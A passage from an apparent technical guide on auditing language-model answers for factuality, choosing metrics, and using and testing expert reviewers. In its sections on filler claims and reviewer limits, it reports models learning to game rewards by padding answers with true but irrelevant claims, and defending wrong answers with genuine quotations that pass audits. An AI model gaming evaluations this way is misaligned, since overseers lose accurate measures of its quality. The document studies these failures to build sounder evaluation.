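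Lamparth and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no score computed on a fixed set of answers, such as a benchmark for reward models, can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or removes real quality. This holds even if developers know the true quality of every answer in the set. The proof applies the same reward and correction to four starting models. All scores on the fixed set are identical, but training leads to a different outcome for each model. To tell the outcomes apart, developers have to measure both the quality and several features of the answers that the trained model writes.

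Another of their experiments shows how a correction can pass such a test and still fail in use. They applied a published method that removes the overall trend between length and reward. With all prompts pooled, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But training and answer selection compare answers to the same prompt, and among those answers it rose from 0.10 to 0.12. A reviewer who uses regression should therefore check whether the longer of two answers to the same question still tends to score higher.

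For a human review, this means measuring length, stated confidence, flattery and formatting in the answers from before and after training, including any of these features the developer did not try to correct. Any feature that changed noticeably belongs in the regression or in the rewriting instructions. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published attempts to correct such biases and found none with enough reported information to rule out substitution. They advise developers who measure several features to claim only that they found no substitution among those features.

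## Auditing answers claim by claim

Style control adjusts people's votes but still depends on them, while a factuality audit relies on sources. Reviewers split each answer into single claims, check each claim against a source and count the results. This should catch a fabricated statistic that a faithful rewrite would preserve. The third measure in the simple model above has to respond to substance and hardly at all to style, so an audit is a candidate for it.

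### The procedure

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established the method in *FActScore*, and later studies have refined it. Suppose an answer contains this invented sentence: "Without question the boldest bridge of its age, the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 and held the record for the longest suspension span until 1981." An auditor would take these steps:

1. Split the sentence into claims that make sense on their own. Here they are that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, and that it held the record for the longest suspension span until 1981.
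2. Drop whatever no source could settle, such as "the boldest bridge of its age".
3. Look for a source without using the answer's wording, because a search for the claim as written may bring up pages that repeat the same mistake. "Which bridge took the record from the Golden Gate Bridge, and when?" leads to the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge, which opened in 1964.
4. Label each claim supported, contradicted or undecided. The opening date is supported and the record is contradicted.
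5. Give a share of the claims to a second person, who labels them without seeing the first set of labels.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) labels a claim supported only if the evidence supports every part of it, and contradicted if the evidence contradicts any part. It labels all other claims undecided, including those on which sources conflict. Auditors comparing a model before and after training should mix the claims from both versions and hide which version each came from.

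### Where tone can still mislead an auditor

Splitting an answer into claims removes most of its tone before anyone checks a fact. An auditor who sees only the claim about the record never reads "without question" and has no first impression of the whole answer to carry over. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study, who missed most of the errors in assertive answers, were checking whole answers. A claim-level audit would have required them to name a source for each claim or mark it undecided. That should help a good deal, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with claim-level checking, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

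Tone can still affect which claims people check. A long answer may contain 30 or 40 claims, and an auditor who picks out the doubtful ones while reading will tend to skip those that sound certain. Min and colleagues found that claims late in an answer were supported less often than early ones, so an auditor who checks from the top until time runs out will also tend to miss errors. Choosing claims at random avoids both problems. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) instead sampled claims by importance and risk, which is also sound if the rule is fixed before anyone reads the answers. Each hedge also has to stay with its claim when the answer is split, or cautious answers will appear to contain errors that aren't there.

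Undecided claims leave more room for bias. Annotators who checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted and 42% undecided. When an answer's confident tone makes a claim seem plausible, an auditor can easily accept partial evidence as full support.

An audit's result can also depend on how it counts undecided claims, which auditors can neither confirm nor refute. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that a language model wrote from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share shown to be false stayed below 2%. Precision on the most obscure subjects is therefore 56% if undecided claims count as errors, but above 96% if they are left out. *LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects, but the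 audit can't establish this because nobody could check the undecided claims. Auditors should report undecided claims separately and calculate precision both ways. If the share of undecided claims rises after training, the model may have learned to make claims that are hard to check.

Citations can also lead reviewers to accept unsupported claims. In the answers of PerplexityAI, a search-based system that Min and colleagues tested in 2023, unsupported sentences had citations about as often as supported ones (37.6% versus 36.0%). Some audits check citations directly. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each claim against its cited source, giving 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none, then averages the scores.

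Such a check shows whether an answer reports its sources faithfully. Huang and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover claims without citations and that a cited source can be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. To find out whether a claim is true, an auditor has to look beyond the answer's own references. Courts have begun to deal with the narrower problem of whether sources are reported faithfully. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed a rule in September 2026 that a person must verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

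### FActScore and SAFE

Min and colleagues asked three commercial systems to write biographies of 183 people. A language model listed the claims in each biography, and freelancers corrected the list. Other freelancers then labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. A system's FActScore is the share of claims that are supported, averaged over the requests it answered. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%.

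Two freelancers independently labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims and cost about $4 each to check, which covers only 10 to 16 minutes of work at the freelancers' pay of $15 to $25 an hour. That was probably enough time because most of the evidence for a biography is in one Wikipedia article, so an audit of answers about medicine or law is likely to cost much more.

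To save this cost, Min and colleagues also had language models check the claims against retrieved Wikipedia passages. The best automatic checker for each of the three systems came within two points of the human score, but no single checker was best for all three. One that used ChatGPT was off by 0.8 points for PerplexityAI but overrated ChatGPT's own biographies by 6.8 points. Using the same automatic checker on both versions of a model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since training may change the answers in a way that leads the checker to score them more leniently.

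In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies with LongFact, a set of GPT-4-written prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE uses a language model to split an answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, drop irrelevant claims and check the rest with Google searches. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4 took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another, and that the fixed prompt text for two of SAFE's steps alone cost about $1.70.

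The VeriScore paper also criticised how SAFE splits answers into claims. SAFE kept opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number", and it split one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, so that statement counted four times. VeriScore extracts only claims that a source could confirm or refute. Three raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments.

### Automated audits in 2025 and 2026

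Automated audits have become much faster. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that the original VeriScore takes about 60 calls to models and search engines, and about 100 seconds, to check one 14-sentence answer. *VeriFastScore* instead trained one small model to extract and verify all the claims together. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) ran VeriScore's steps in parallel and needed less than five seconds per answer, fast enough to use the result as a training reward.

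Models now split answers into claims fairly reliably. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors examined 410 automatically extracted claims and found that one misstated the answer and 13 made no sense without their context. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, 11 of 120 passages had splitting errors, mostly minor.

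Checking the claims is harder. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested two automatic checkers against FActScore's human labels, which they matched 83% and 84% of the time. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two authors labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore matched 84% of the labels they agreed on. They confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections.

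A developer can use confirmation rates like these to correct an automated result. If the checker accepts 80% of the claims, the corrected precision is 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.85, because people would confirm 97% of the accepted claims and overturn 35% of the rejections. The developer should measure these rates on its own answers, with a separate sample for each model version. People should mostly recheck rejected claims, where the checker makes more of its mistakes.

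The source used to check claims can matter more than the choice of model. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and their ranking changed. Auditors therefore have to use the same kind of source for both versions. They should also split each answer into claims only once and keep the list, since two automated runs on the same answers produced identical lists less than half the time.

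Models still make many errors, though fewer on familiar test questions. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows error rates between 0.6% and 5.7% for five of its models on LongFact and FActScore prompts when they could search the web. But *GauntletScore* reports that in October 2026 the newest models from four leading developers had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on a test of summarising a given document. Long research reports are harder to audit, and Huang and colleagues write that verifying a single claim in one can take hours. Their checker, which reads whole documents, was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE on such claims. Even specialists made many mistakes when working alone.

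### Which measure to report

After labelling the claims, auditors have to choose a measure, and different measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a typical answer had 8 supported and 2 false claims before training and has 16 supported and 4 false ones afterwards. With S for the number of supported claims and T for the total, the usual measures are:

precision: P = S/T

recall at K: R = min(S/K, 1)

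F1 at K = 2PR/(P + R)

K is the number of supported claims that a complete answer needs. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Both answers have a precision of 0.8. With K = 16, the old answer has a recall of 8/16 = 0.5 and an F1 of 2 × 0.8 × 0.5/1.3 = 0.62. The new answer has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2 × 0.8 × 1/1.8 = 0.89.

| Measure | Old answer | New answer | Apparent conclusion |
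|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% | 80% | No change |
| False claims per answer | 2 | 4 | Worse |
| F1 at K = 16 | 0.62 | 0.89 | Much better |

Precision is the right measure if the developer wants to know how far a reader can trust any one statement, and by that standard the model has not improved. But a model can also raise its precision by saying very little. Amatya and colleagues trained one model whose biographies averaged three words. It had the highest precision and the lowest F1 of the six models they compared.

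The number of false claims per answer matters most when each error can do harm and someone will act on the whole answer, such as a list of drug interactions. For accurate models, the share of answers with at least one error is easier to interpret. If 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, precision is 98% regardless of answer length, but about 18% of answers with 10 claims contain an error, and about 33% of answers with 20 claims do.

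F1 is the right measure if readers need about K facts and the old answer left half of them out. The conclusion depends on K. At K = 8, both answers have full recall and an F1 of 0.89, so F1 shows no gain. At K = 32, F1 rises from 0.38 to 0.62. *HalluLens* (2025) reports a similar effect of K on LongFact, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178.

The usual ways of setting K can reintroduce a preference for length into the audit. LongFact bases K on the lengths people prefer, according to *HalluLens*, so a human bias towards long answers would raise K. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compare. If training has made a model wordier, including its new answers raises the median and makes its old answers look incomplete. It is better to set K from the question itself, before anyone sees the answers. Amatya and colleagues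 found that the only notable gain in F1 from any training method was no longer significant when K for biographies rose from 20 to 23.

Reporting the counts separately avoids hiding these choices in one number. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* does this for four models:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
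| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

gpt-5-main made fewer errors than GPT-4o, but also about one fewer correct claim per answer. The change from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is more clearly an improvement, because errors fell by about two-thirds while the number of correct claims fell only slightly.

The column for major errors also shows why auditors should rate severity. FActScore gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong dose. *VetScore* weights claims by risk instead. Auditors should assign the weights before they know which claims are false.

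### True claims that do not answer the question

A model can raise both its precision and its count of supported claims by adding true statements that nobody asked for, so the worked example does not show whether the eight extra supported claims were worth reading.

Chen and colleagues observed this when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several rewards based on VeriScore and tested the resulting models on six sets of factual questions. The win rates below come from GPT-4o's comparisons of the models' answers before and after training.

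| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

An audit that counted only supported and unsupported claims would have chosen the model in the third row, even though it had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that general, correct statements of little relevance had inflated its precision and detail. Adding a reward for relevance largely solved the problem. However, no people checked these results, and the relevance reward came from a language-model judge, which may have biases of its own.

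Amatya and colleagues rebuilt this training in October 2026, along with four other methods for making models more factual. They found that biographies with more filler claims, meaning supported but irrelevant ones, earned a higher reward. This happens because the main part of the reward is S/(T + 1), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 gets 8/11 = 0.73, and adding six filler claims raises that to 14/17 = 0.82. In a first run without the relevance reward, the model earned 0.93 for factuality with an answer that said it knew nothing about the garden designer Diego Suarez and then described what garden designers do in general.

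The result compares different answers and does not show that training increased filler. The average reward stayed roughly flat over the run, which had about a tenth of the original number of steps. Filler appeared in 36% of the trained model's biographies, compared with up to 46% for the other methods that produced long answers. The study therefore shows that the reward favours filler, but Chen and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that a model can learn to exploit this.

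The original FActScore audit partly guarded against filler, because its freelancers could mark claims as irrelevant, which lowered the score. FActScore's automatic version only checks whether a claim is supported. SAFE has a relevance step, but VeriScore omits it because that step also removed claims worth checking.

An audit therefore needs a second label for each claim, showing whether it gives information the question asked for. Amatya and colleagues told their annotators to judge relevance as if the claim were true, which keeps the two labels separate. The annotators agreed on relevance for 84% of the claims, slightly more often than they agreed on support. But reviewers have no source to check relevance against, so this label leaves more room for their taste. Automatic relevance labels also need a human check, since the annotators agreed with only 55% of a language model's "irrelevant"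 labels.

In the worked example, suppose that 7 of the new answer's 16 supported claims are filler and that the old answer has no filler. The new answer then has 9 relevant supported claims out of 20, compared with 8 out of 10 for the old answer. If only these count as supported, the apparent improvement becomes a decline, with F1 at K = 16 falling from 0.62 for the old answer to 0.50 for the new one.

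Some claims are on topic but tell the reader nothing. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) gives the example "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. It detects such sentences by giving the automatic checker the question in place of the sources. If the question alone supports the sentence, the sentence adds no information. Auditors should also merge near-duplicate claims. In one biography that Amatya and colleagues examined, VeriScore twice credited the statement that a woman was a community leader.

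### What an audit misses

An audit checks the claims an answer makes, so it can't find the ones that are missing. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that was accurate but never explained how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. F1 at K detects a shortage of claims but not the absence of an important one. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead list the required and optional points for each question and measure how many an answer covers. They found that rewards that strictly punished unsupported claims made answers better supported but less complete. Reviewers can write such a list before reading any answers, so that a fluent answer doesn't influence what they consider essential.

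Bad reasoning can also pass an audit if all its premises are true. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the reading model defended wrong answers with genuine quotations, which would have passed. Auditors can list the conclusion as a separate claim, but often no source states or denies it. Song and colleagues give the example of the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Splitting that claim further would lose its meaning, and checking it takes a historian's judgment more than a search.

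A claim-by-claim audit can also miss bad advice. An answer can describe two pension plans correctly and recommend the wrong one for the person asking, and the audit would find no error. VeriScore excludes advice by design, along with opinions and fiction. Song and colleagues found only three checkable claims per hundred sentences in stories, which leaves almost nothing to audit. Other tasks need different checks. A program has to be run on tests that the model did not train on, and someone has to compare a summary of a private contract with the contract itself.

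## What expert reviewers catch and miss

An answer can pass a claim-by-claim audit and still reason badly, leave out something important or give unsuitable advice. Someone who knows the subject is more likely to notice, but studies call reviewers experts if they have any one of three things: knowledge of the subject, training in the rating task, or time. Reviewers who know the subject can recognise an error or a gap without a hint. Those trained in the rating task apply the same written definitions in the same way. Those with enough time can run the code or open the clinical guideline. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues knew the subject but had only ten minutes per program, and OpenAI's testers knew the company's rules for model behaviour but were not checking facts.

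### Programmers with two minutes per answer

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) collected ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Two of the researchers labelled the answers sentence by sentence, using the accepted human answers, official documentation and tutorials. They found errors in 52% of the answers and unnecessary material in 77%. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer would report at once. Nearly half were logic errors, in code that could look normal.

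Twelve programmers with three to eight years of experience, all but one of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. Each had 20 minutes for up to eight questions, and ChatGPT's answer was wrong on five of the eight. They could run code and search the web, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and failed to recognise a wrong answer 39% of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. If they had ignored correctness altogether, about 63% of these choices would have been wrong, so correctness does not seem to have guided them. However, there were only about 20 such choices, and the programmers correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's 81% of the time, so their opinion of ChatGPT may also have affected their preferences.

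These reviewers knew the subject but had no training in the rating task. They got through about five questions each, with two minutes per answer. The researchers who found the errors spent 216 person-hours labelling, or about 25 minutes per answer. They had also practised, rewriting their definitions several times after a first trial in which the two labellers agreed only moderately (0.45 on a scale that corrects for chance). Their agreement on new answers then rose to 0.83.

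Half of the twelve programmers blamed a lack of expertise for the errors they missed. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching errors in answers about it, but twelve people are too few to rule one out. Seven said the answers' logical, comprehensive and readable explanations had convinced them. So the study is better evidence about hurried reviewers than about the limits of programming knowledge.

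### What specialists look for

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired specialists with degrees and work experience in seven fields to choose between two answers to a question and explain the choice in a paragraph. The specialists spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of the specialists' explanations with 50 that crowd workers had written for an earlier project.

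Specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and crowd workers in 20. Specialists chose an answer for its completeness 12 times and crowd workers 6 times. Crowd workers more often chose based on conciseness or specific detail. One specialist preferred an answer about baldness because it covered two causes where the other covered one, and added that both had left out genetics. A reviewer who didn't already know that genetics can cause baldness could hardly have noticed the omission.

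The comparison is loose because the two groups judged different questions, and the specialists' explanations were about three times as long, which left more room to mention accuracy. The study also had no answer key, so it shows that specialists think about errors more, but not how many they catch. Both groups most often chose based on how easy the answer was to understand.

Another 2023 study, Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, did control the errors by having a language model write deliberately flawed answers, some with factual mistakes, some too short and some in poor English. Wu and Aji compared ratings from crowd workers, experts and language models, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Asking for separate ratings of accuracy and other qualities made model judges noticeably better at marking down factual errors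 but did not significantly help crowd workers. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers also had trouble marking down factual errors when they rated accuracy separately.

### Specialists, lay reviewers and judges on the same answers

Some faults are hard for lay reviewers to see even when the fault has been described to them. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people's Reddit posts about their troubles. The model replied to each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers looked for endorsement, which means agreeing with the person's account of what happened or who is to blame. Telling someone that a friend obviously doesn't respect them is endorsement, while telling them that the friend's silence must have hurt is comfort.

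Two raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 replies without knowing which instruction had produced them. Ninety-four lay people, about three per reply, used a simplified version of the same coding scheme. Two recent models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, served as judges. The lay majority found a form of endorsement in 18 of the 30 cases where both trained raters had marked it present, and in 14% of the cases where both had marked it absent.

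The friend instruction increased endorsement and the therapist instruction reduced it, according to the judges' scores on the full set of about 9,000 replies. Lay people nonetheless rated the two kinds of reply almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Reviewers who spot-checked only for helpfulness would have found almost no difference between them. The lay raters were reading about other people's problems, and Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone. Endorsement can also be right, such as when someone has been treated unfairly.

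In this study, the judges agreed with the trained raters more closely than the lay people did. On endorsement, each judge's agreement with the trained raters' average was about 0.64, compared with 0.41 for the lay average. A current judge with a detailed coding scheme can evidently do better than untrained people. But nobody had trained GPT-5.6 to raise these judges' scores, and such training could make the judges less reliable.

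GPT-4, an older judge, agreed less with the specialists. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between pairs of answers in their own field (25 pairs per field) and explain their choices. GPT-4 did the same. The specialists objected to outdated dietary claims and to diagnoses based on a few vague symptoms, problems that GPT-4 often overlooked. GPT-4 also tended to prefer the more detailed answer, while the specialists wanted only as much detail as a client could use.

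Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the specialists by four percentage points. Lay people comparing the same answers agreed with GPT-4 significantly more when it did not have this instruction. Szymanski and colleagues had expected LLM judges to resemble lay people, because lay people supply most of the ratings used in training.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated chatbots' answers to medical questions. Lay people found the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete harder to understand. With Gemini, however, lay people placed more trust in the answers that physicians rated more accurate. How well lay approval reflects accuracy may therefore depend on the model.

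*LitReview Arena* (2026) compared expert and model judgments of literature reviews written by AI agents. Pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time on which review was more useful overall. Two model judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every question, even where they matched the experts poorly. The paper attributes this to the judges' shared preference for fluent, well-formatted text. That is an interpretation, but random error could not have produced so much agreement.

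### How far specialists agree with one another

Specialists' verdicts are only useful as a standard if different specialists would give similar ones. In the study by Xu and colleagues, agreement corrected for chance ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, and three of the seven fields had a single specialist, so nobody could measure it. Two further studies report both kinds of agreement. *PRBench* (2025) had experts and judges mark whether answers to professional questions met each item on a list of criteria. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had experts compare research reports that AI systems had produced. The measures differ, so the figures can be compared only within a row:

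| Study | Task | Two specialists | Judge and specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues | Better answer, dietetics | 75% | 64% |
| Szymanski and colleagues | Better answer, mental health | 72% | 60% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Better research report | 58% | 68% |
| *PRBench* | Criteria met or not | 0.59 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Chi and colleagues | Comfort | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.72 |
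| Chi and colleagues | Endorsement | 0.40 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

In the rows for research reports and endorsement, the judge seems to agree with specialists better than they agree with each other. Part of the endorsement result comes from comparing the judge with an average. If any two specialists' ratings correlate at r, a third specialist of the same quality would correlate with the average of the first two at

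r / √((1 + r)/2)

because averaging cancels some of the random error. With r = 0.40 this gives 0.48, which is still below the judges' figures. But the estimate of 0.40 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64, and r = 0.64 would give 0.71. (Chi and colleagues report a measure that differs slightly from a correlation, so the calculation is approximate.) They warn against concluding that the judges did better than the trained raters. *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026) gives the same warning about GPT-4.1, which also appeared to agree with an average of two experts better than they agreed with each other.

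The research reports need a different explanation because there the judge was compared with individual experts. Two experts choosing at random would agree half the time, so 58% agreement means the actual experts had little common standard to measure the judge against. The judge's 68% is based on only ten pairs of reports, with an interval from 54% to 80%.

How much reviewers agree depends heavily on what they are judging. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), agreement among experts was 0.80 on whether a summary was consistent with its source text, but 0.40 on whether it had picked out the relevant points. Agreement between experts and crowd workers never exceeded 0.25. Agreement can be even lower when reviewers give broad scores. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored management advice from 1 to 5, and the average correlation between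 pairs of experts was 0.16. Nearly all the scores were close to the maximum, so small differences of taste were enough to change the ranking. The experts may have agreed that most of the advice was good, but their scores could not reliably show which answer was better.

### Verdicts that agree for different reasons

Two evaluators can also agree on a verdict but disagree about the fault. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice when a medical answer leaves out something a patient needs. In one of its two datasets, clinicians had listed what was missing from 540 answers and how much harm each omission could do. The judges were Llama 3.3-70B, a medical version of Llama and GPT-5 Mini, each with several sets of grading instructions.

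On that dataset, the judges could barely distinguish complete answers from incomplete ones. Given one of each, the best judge would have scored the complete answer higher about 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On a second, easier dataset, the best figure was 66%. When a judge and a clinician both marked an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. In one example, the clinician flagged a missing warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge flagged a missing warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy.

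Two clinicians might also name different omissions, so the judges' errors may not explain all of the mismatch. But the result is still a problem for any review that collects only grades. If a specialist and a judge both give an answer two out of five, the developer will count this as agreement. Yet a model trained to score well with the judge would add the pre-eclampsia warning and still omit the weights.

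### A procedure for specialist review

These results suggest a procedure in which specialists report particular faults and a source decides whether they are right.

1. Match the specialist to the question. A degree in the field may not be enough, since a psychologist who treats anxiety may know little about autism. Reviewers should rate how well they know each topic before they see the answers, and pass on questions outside their competence. Kabir and colleagues did both.

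2. Ask for the error and its evidence. The reviewer copies the faulty sentence, says what is wrong, names a source and rates the possible harm. One of the specialists hired by Xu and colleagues noticed an answer that credited blood thinners with breaking up clots. The entry would quote that claim, state that blood thinners do not dissolve existing clots, and cite a pharmacology reference. Omissions go on a separate list, with the reason the reader needs each one. The overall verdict comes last.

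3. Collect each reviewer's entries before any discussion. Reviewers should see neither each other's entries nor the judge's score, and should not know which version of the model wrote an answer. *Tiny Moves* (2026) kept its two expert raters apart in this way and gave them the same instructions as the judge.

4. Settle disagreements by a source. If one reviewer reports an error and the other doesn't, someone checks the cited evidence and, for code, runs the program. A vote or the opinion of the more senior reviewer would only replace one judgment with another. If no source decides the matter, the entry stays open, and the report says how many there were.

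The fourth step differs from a common way of combining reviewers. *Tiny Moves* counted an error only when both experts had reported it, which reduces false alarms but discards many of the real errors they find. Suppose two specialists each catch 60% of the errors, roughly the rate of Kabir and colleagues' programmers, and miss errors independently. Both will report 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the errors, while at least one will report 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. Checking every reported error against a source keeps the 84% and removes the false alarms. In practice the gain will be smaller, because both reviewers tend to miss the most convincing errors.

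Reviewers should have brief training before all this. They can label about 20 answers separately, compare their entries, rewrite any definition that caused confusion and try again on new answers, as Kabir and colleagues did. Discussion is useful here because these answers do not count towards the result. Developers can also give reviewers a few answers twice, some days apart, to measure how often they agree with themselves, much as *CQA-Eval* (2025) did with clinical experts.

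### What specialist review costs

Xu and colleagues paid $3.25 per judgment, or $845 for 260. At 15 to 30 minutes per judgment, that is $6.50 to $13 an hour. Few doctors or lawyers would work for so little, so it is better to budget in hours than in dollars. If two specialists each reviewed answers to 100 questions from before and after training, at the 25 minutes per answer that Kabir and colleagues needed, they would spend a total of about 167 hours.

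Developers usually save money by using fewer reviewers per answer. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) assigned each question to one of 15 physicians, who assessed all four chatbots' answers to it, so a strict reviewer was equally strict with each chatbot. But with one opinion per question, the study could not measure how often physicians disagree. A reasonable compromise is to have one specialist review both versions' answers to each question and a second specialist repeat a random sample of the reviews.

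Another way to save time is to have specialists write the criteria and let others apply them. *PRBench* compares four graders, and three of them (two model judges and the human experts) agreed with an expert about equally well on whether an answer met a given criterion. The criteria already contain much of the knowledge needed, so the grader mainly has to recognise whether the answer meets each one. But the criteria won't cover every mistake, and a model trained on them will learn to satisfy them, so specialists should still read some answers without them.

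Letting a judge decide which answers a specialist sees is riskier. DeLucia and colleagues calculated that clinicians would still have to read 90 to 92% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones this way. They would skip only the answers that the judge rated most complete, and after a model is trained on the judge's scores, those are the answers most likely to contain errors that the judge rewards.

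### Specialists' own taste in prose

Specialists also respond to how an answer is written. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, dietitians and psychologists preferred answers that were warm, encouraging and clearly organised, and that told the reader to consult a professional. GPT-4 also favoured answers that recommended a professional, and sometimes those with a positive tone. Referring someone with symptoms of schizophrenia to a psychologist is good advice, but a model can learn to end every answer with a referral, and both the judge and the specialist may then reward it where it adds nothing.

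In Xu and colleagues' study, specialists in law and economics preferred GPT-3's answers to popular human ones 90% of the time, while historians did so only 24% of the time. GPT-3 may have been better at explaining economics than history. But the human answers came from an internet forum, so the specialists may also have favoured prose that sounded more like their profession's. Hosking and colleagues found that a confident tone hid errors from crowd workers. Nobody knows whether a confident professional tone hides errors from specialists as effectively, because neither Xu and colleagues nor Szymanski and colleagues varied the tone of an answer while keeping its errors the same.

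Specialist knowledge could make the problem worse, because a reviewer who sees the right terms in the right order may assume that the writer understands the subject, as a colleague who wrote that way usually would, and check less carefully. Asking for a source with every reported error does not prevent this, because a reviewer who doesn't suspect an error won't report one. Reviewers can therefore also cite a source for each of a few randomly chosen claims that they believe are correct.

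## Measuring the reviewers with known answers and planted errors

The records of a review can't show how many errors the reviewers missed. To find out, the people running the review have to include answers whose errors they already know. They can then calculate sensitivity, the share of wrong answers that reviewers flag, and specificity, the share of right answers that they pass. The wrong-answer approval rate, which rose after training in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, is 100% minus the sensitivity.

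Each version of the model needs its own measurement of reviewer sensitivity, because training may have made errors harder to notice. Overall accuracy can't replace the two rates. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a reviewer who passes everything is right 90% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero.

### Questions with a known answer

A developer can mix some questions that have verified answers into the set that both versions of the model answer. Reviewers should not know which questions these are. For code, a full test suite replaces the answer key. Reviewers must not see the tests, and the model must not have trained on them, or a program may pass and still be wrong. The advantage of this method is that reviewers face the model's own errors, along with any persuasive argument the model built around them.

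Careful labelling can also turn ordinary answers into test items. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users' prompts, which high-quality raters had labelled accurate or inaccurate. The researchers then recruited 475 other people online to judge the sentences, with web search allowed. They were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the five or six ratings per sentence raised this to 80.6%, so pooling removed only about a fifth of the mistakes.

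Questions with answer keys may not represent open-ended work. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) compared the errors in model-written code on ClassEval, a benchmark of programming exercises, with those in code for real projects. On ClassEval, 72% of the errors were failed assertions, in which the program runs but gives a result the test doesn't expect. In the real projects, that share was 54 to 66 percentage points lower, while the share of errors from trying to use a method or property that doesn't exist was 44 to 47 points higher. A programmer's success at finding wrong results in tidy exercises is therefore weak evidence of how many errors they would notice in a real project.

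Accurate models also make few errors to test reviewers with. If the new version gets 90% of the questions right, 100 questions yield only ten wrong answers, so each one a reviewer misses lowers the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points.

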